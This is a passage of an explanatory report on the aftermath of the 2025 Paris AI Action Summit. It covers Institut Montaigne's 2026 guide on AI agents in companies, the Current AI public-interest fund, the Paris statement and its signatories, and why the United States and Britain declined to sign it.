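Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses", possibly as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought governments needed to address the security risks much faster. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, also thought the summit had neglected serious risks. The American technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy, however, welcomed the change of emphasis.

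They disagreed partly about how soon AI could become very dangerous. Before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment had accepted that reasonable people could differ on this, and thought the regulation that followed from each view mattered more for relations between countries. If the dangers are close, a year spent on investment pledges is wasted, but if they are distant or exaggerated, strict rules could slow useful technology and help the companies that already lead.

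In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that the change would last. Many people had concluded from Paris that concern about AI safety was obsolete, he wrote, but opinion on AI had changed greatly each year since 2022, and he expected it to change again in 2026. He compared the mood to the early months of Covid, when people first dismissed the threat and then predicted a permanently transformed society.

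Institut Montaigne cannot be placed firmly on either side. Its March 2025 report accepted the summit's focus on investment but criticised the lack of a strategy behind it. On European rules in general, the institute leaned towards those who wanted less regulation. But it did not withdraw its proposals for testing advanced models, and the report lists the January 2024 note among its related publications.

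### The guide for companies of June 2026

By 2026 the institute had shifted its attention from infrastructure to the companies that use AI. That year it published *IA en entreprise*, a note d'action. Its main author is Charleyne Biondi, a fellow of the institute who works for the credit rating agency Moody's. De Bailliencourt and Stephen Shibel, the institute's resident expert on innovation and technology, co-wrote it.

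The starting point was the arrival of AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with a company's software and data instead of only answering questions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was singled out as the most striking example. A company that gives an agent part of a real process has to decide what to delegate and who is responsible for the result.

The share of French companies using AI had risen from 33 to 40 percent in a year, yet 95 percent of AI projects had produced no measurable gain. The authors concluded that companies were adopting AI fast enough but integrating it badly. They described three pitfalls:

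- Strategic delay, when a company waits to see what happens.
- Superficial integration, when it gives staff AI tools but leaves its processes as they were.
- Captive dependence, when its know-how and records become so entangled with one supplier's system that it can no longer control the price or leave.

The authors considered captive dependence the most worrying because it looks like success.

Both figures need some caution. The adoption rate comes from a survey by Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services and whose parent group is a member of the institute. The 95 percent comes from a 2025 study by a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it is weak evidence about the newer agents that are the note's main subject. De Bailliencourt also writes that companies that reorganise around AI create five to ten times as much value as those that only automate existing tasks.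 Even if this is right, well-run companies may be more likely to reorganise, which would explain part of the difference.

The institute addressed three recommendations to company directors and four to public authorities.

| | Recommendation | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrate AI methodically | Start with processes where the value is high and deployment feasible, taking account of how critical the decisions are; state who may authorise what |
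| 2 | Redefine the job of middle managers | Managers decide what to delegate to agents and answer for the quality of the results |
| 3 | Keep human control | Train teams during real projects; decide what people must keep doing themselves |
| 4 | Use public procurement to set a standard | The state buys only systems whose data, processes and rules it can move to another supplier |
| 5 | Share public data and experience | The state explains its data in a form that agents can interpret, and publishes what it learns from its own projects |
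| 6 | Create a tax credit for small and medium-sized companies | It would cover data preparation, redesign of processes, control of agents and training |
| 7 | Support independent European infrastructure for agents | Policy favours open, portable systems; Dust, n8n and Prisme.ai serve as examples |

The seventh recommendation is based on the authors' view that language models are interchangeable and that foreign companies have already won that market. In their view, two other layers of software make a company distinctive: the orchestrator, which decides which agent does what and in which order, and the context engine, which supplies agents with the company's knowledge. A European company that controls those layers can replace one model with another.

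That protects a customer against a single supplier that raises its prices. It offers less protection if every good model comes from one country whose government restricts access to them all. In 2023, when it hoped French companies would rival OpenAI, the institute had seen more value in making models.

The institute's reasoning has otherwise stayed much the same. In each publication, it assumed that Europe could not lead in every field and looked for one that was still open: safe AI in 2023, edge computing in 2025, and in 2026 the software that connects models to a company's work.

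Some of the earlier concern with safety remains. The note warns that staff can gradually lose skills they no longer practise, and says people should remain able to take over from an agent. It distinguishes observing what a system does from deciding what it is allowed to do, and reports that only one company in five has a mature way of governing its agents. To claim the tax credit, a company would have to let auditors check its systems' decisions, in line with the AI Act and ANSSI standards.

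These measures, however, address a different danger from the one Institut Montaigne stressed in 2023, when it called the alignment of AI systems with the general interest a major issue and warned that failures could threaten national and international security. The main obstacle to using AI, which in 2023 was unreliable systems, is now the way companies organise themselves. De Bailliencourt describes small and medium-sized firms as caught between pressure to adopt AI at once and "paralysing" caution. The control the institute now recommends is mostly a company's control over its own processes and suppliers. None of the seven recommendations, as set out in the executive summary, includes state testing of advanced models before their release.

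## Current AI and the declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign

Besides the investment pledges, the summit's best-known results were the Paris statement and Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI. Current AI started with $400 million in commitments but awarded its first grants, worth $3.2 million, only in June 2026. Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement. The United States and Britain did not, although both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. Neither Institut Montaigne nor its named experts are known to have commented on Current AI or the two refusals.

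### How Current AI was meant to work

Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, founded Current AI as a grant-making non-profit. He was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, one of Current AI's main funders and part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The other main funders were the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). France provided €100 million, about a quarter of the total.

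Nine countries joined as partners: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Paris statement also announces a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" with nine founding members. The description fits Current AI, though the statement does not name it, and the founding members are the same countries except that India replaces Switzerland.

Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That probably includes the first $400 million, because the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* describes the $2.5 billion as "a total". If so, Current AI still had $2.1 billion to raise.

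Tisné told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that public-interest AI was short of data rather than computing power, as Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. The data needed to help cure cancer or analyse government policy is often not on the internet. Governments hold some of it but do not make it easy to use, and they could create other datasets that companies cannot. Current AI therefore planned to pay for new public datasets, with safeguards for privacy.

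Current AI would also support small models built for particular uses, which need less energy and are easier for developers to check for bias. Other grants would fund open-source tools, to keep a few companies with closed models from controlling the technology. Grants for accountability would cover transparency, public engagement and audits of models and datasets.

The emphasis on data makes more sense for small, specialised models than for a rival to the largest commercial systems. Such a rival would also need enormous computing power, and $400 million was less than half a percent of the €109 billion that Macron had just announced. Google's role is also open to question, because a free public alternative could compete with its products. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit: UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* quotes Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British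 research body, who welcomed the fund on condition that it received enough support and kept "real independence".

### What Current AI had done by late 2026

Current AI took more than a year to start making grants. It announced an interim committee in May 2025, and in July Current AI (2025) said it had backing of "over $400 million". Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, later became chief executive.

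Commitments to Current AI were still only just above $400 million in July 2026, the date of the latest known figures, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Raising $2.5 billion in five years requires an average of $500 million a year, so after 17 months Current AI was well behind that pace. Fundraising need not be even, but there was little sign of new money on the scale it wanted.

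The first grants went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. They funded datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. The $3.2 million was less than 1 percent of the commitments, although Current AI must also have spent money on staff and its own projects. Bdeir rejected the idea that the sum was too small to matter, saying that scale "is not always the measure". That argument is reasonable for a dataset in a little-used language, but harder to accept for an organisation that wants to give the whole world a "public option" for AI.

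Current AI focused first on language. Bdeir argued that large companies build multilingual models to enter new markets, whether or not the speakers agree. For some Indigenous languages, developers had trained models on missionaries' Bible translations before the communities had consented. She conceded that none of the four organisations had fully worked out who should own such data.

Current AI had also helped to build two products. Suno Sutra, which it developed with the Indian government's language unit, is a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Alpha Chat is an experimental open-source chatbot that ten organisations, including Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, built in seven weeks and launched in Geneva in July 2026.

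Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions. EPFL, one of those institutions, describes the project in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete all their data with one click, and displays the tools it uses during a conversation.

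Alpha Chat is good evidence that developers can quickly combine existing open-source parts into a working product, but it does not show that many people will choose it over free commercial chatbots, and no figures on its use are known. It was the first stage of AI Potluck, a 12-month project, so the finished product is not due until about mid-2027. AI Potluck's website, *AI built and owned by the public*, was still online at the start of December 2026.

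### What the Paris statement contains

The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs. Signatories affirmed six priorities, and the text mentions practical measures for some of them.

| Priority | Measure in the statement |
|---|---|
| Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides | The public-interest platform and incubator |
| AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | Continued work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information |
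| Innovation without market concentration | No separate measure |
| A good effect on work and labour markets | A network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs |
| AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Closer international cooperation | Support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel |

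The declaration's fifth paragraph covers safety in three sentences. The signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for improving cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to information integrity, such as AI-generated falsehoods.

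The statement does not mention the dangers that had most worried governments at Bletchley Park, which were the use of AI to make weapons or attack computer networks and people losing control of advanced systems. It also does not mention Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, the AI safety institutes or the testing of models before release. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI. Marcus complained that it did not build on the earlier summits' safety commitments and offered no tools for holding companies accountable for harm.

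Governments did more about safety in Paris than the statement suggests. In *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes work under the "Trust in AI" theme on the scientific report and on companies' safety commitments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members included the United States and Britain, also held its second meeting during the summit. But this was work for officials and specialists, and the leaders left most of it out of the statement.

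Signatories of the Paris statement "recognize" needs and "underline" concerns but accept no legal duties, deadlines or penalties. The statement falls far short of the "Paris Agreement on AI" that Milo Rignell hoped for in Institut Montaigne's 2024 note.

### How many countries signed

The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It appears at the end of the French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names in English. All 27 EU member states signed individually, as did China, India and Japan.

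Another official version caused some of the confusion. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has the same date, also numbers its countries from 1 to 58, but it lists only 57 because Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing. It adds 15 other bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. This was probably the earlier list. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, and Cambodia may have been one of them.

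Computer Weekly reported that 61 countries signed the declaration, as did AL24 News in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), which attributed the figure to the Élysée. No known list has 61 countries on it. Someone may have misread the earlier list, where the European Commission is number 61. The Council of Europe is number 64, which might explain why HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories.

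The United States and Britain were the most prominent countries that did not sign the declaration, but not the only ones. Participants came from more than 100 countries, although some countries may have sent only researchers or company staff.

### The American position

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign. The best guide to its thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and promised policies that favoured growth. He wanted international rules that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

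In his speech, Vance said the United States would not accept tighter rules on American technology companies abroad, and he called such rules a terrible mistake for the countries that made them. He criticised cooperation with China. He also said AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.

These views do not fully explain the refusal, because the Paris statement regulates nothing and Vance agreed with parts of it. The signatories wanted AI to improve productivity and working conditions, and he promised a "pro-worker growth path" and said AI would never replace human beings. His objections apply more clearly to the approach behind the statement, which China had signed and which supports a larger role for the UN in discussing AI. This is an inference from his speech, however, and the American government did not give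 it as a reason.

### The British reasons

Britain at first gave only a general explanation. On 11 February a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. A government spokesperson then told The Guardian, in comments reproduced by HCAMag, that the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security.

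Both complaints fit the text. The signatories listed many international bodies that work on AI and asked them to avoid duplication, but did not decide which body should do what. They also did not discuss national security. A defender of the statement could reply that earlier summits, including Britain's own, were also limited to civil uses, but this is only a partial answer because terrorists and hostile states can misuse a civilian model.

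The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The British government said it wanted a more specific text, while Vance was mainly concerned that governments would regulate too much.

The American and British governments had time to consider whether to sign. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU member states received a text for adoption on 7 February, and American and British officials had probably seen one by then too.

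### What commentators suspected

Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the American refusal was unsurprising because the Trump administration disliked terms such as "inclusive", "equitable" and "sustainable". She could not tell whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

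No public evidence conclusively shows why Britain did not sign the declaration. The official explanation does not rule out a wish to please the United States, since governments rarely admit to such motives. But Britain did sign an agreement on sustainability in Paris, which it might have avoided if its only aim had been to stay close to Washington.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the refusal to sign could damage Britain's reputation as a leader in safe AI. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the signatures mattered much less than the institutions and money that came out of the summit, such as Current AI. He had seen many government events end in "statements and handshakes and warm words". Current AI has started slowly, so the contrast he drew looks weaker than it did in February 2025.

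### Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration

A year after Paris, the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. ThePrint (2026) lists them among the signatories, along with China, France, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Sources again differ on the number of signatories. ThePrint counts 88 countries, but its list includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, which is probably correct. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91.

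The New Delhi declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI the basis for public trust and for economic and social benefits, but it contains no concrete commitments. Its initiatives, such as a plan to share research capacity between countries, are voluntary. It also stresses that everyone should share fairly in the benefits of AI. The Trump administration signed it anyway, so language about fairness alone is less likely to explain why it rejected the Paris statement. It is unclear why the American and British governments changed course. Britain's endorsement is especially hard to explain because it had complained that the Paris statement was too vague.
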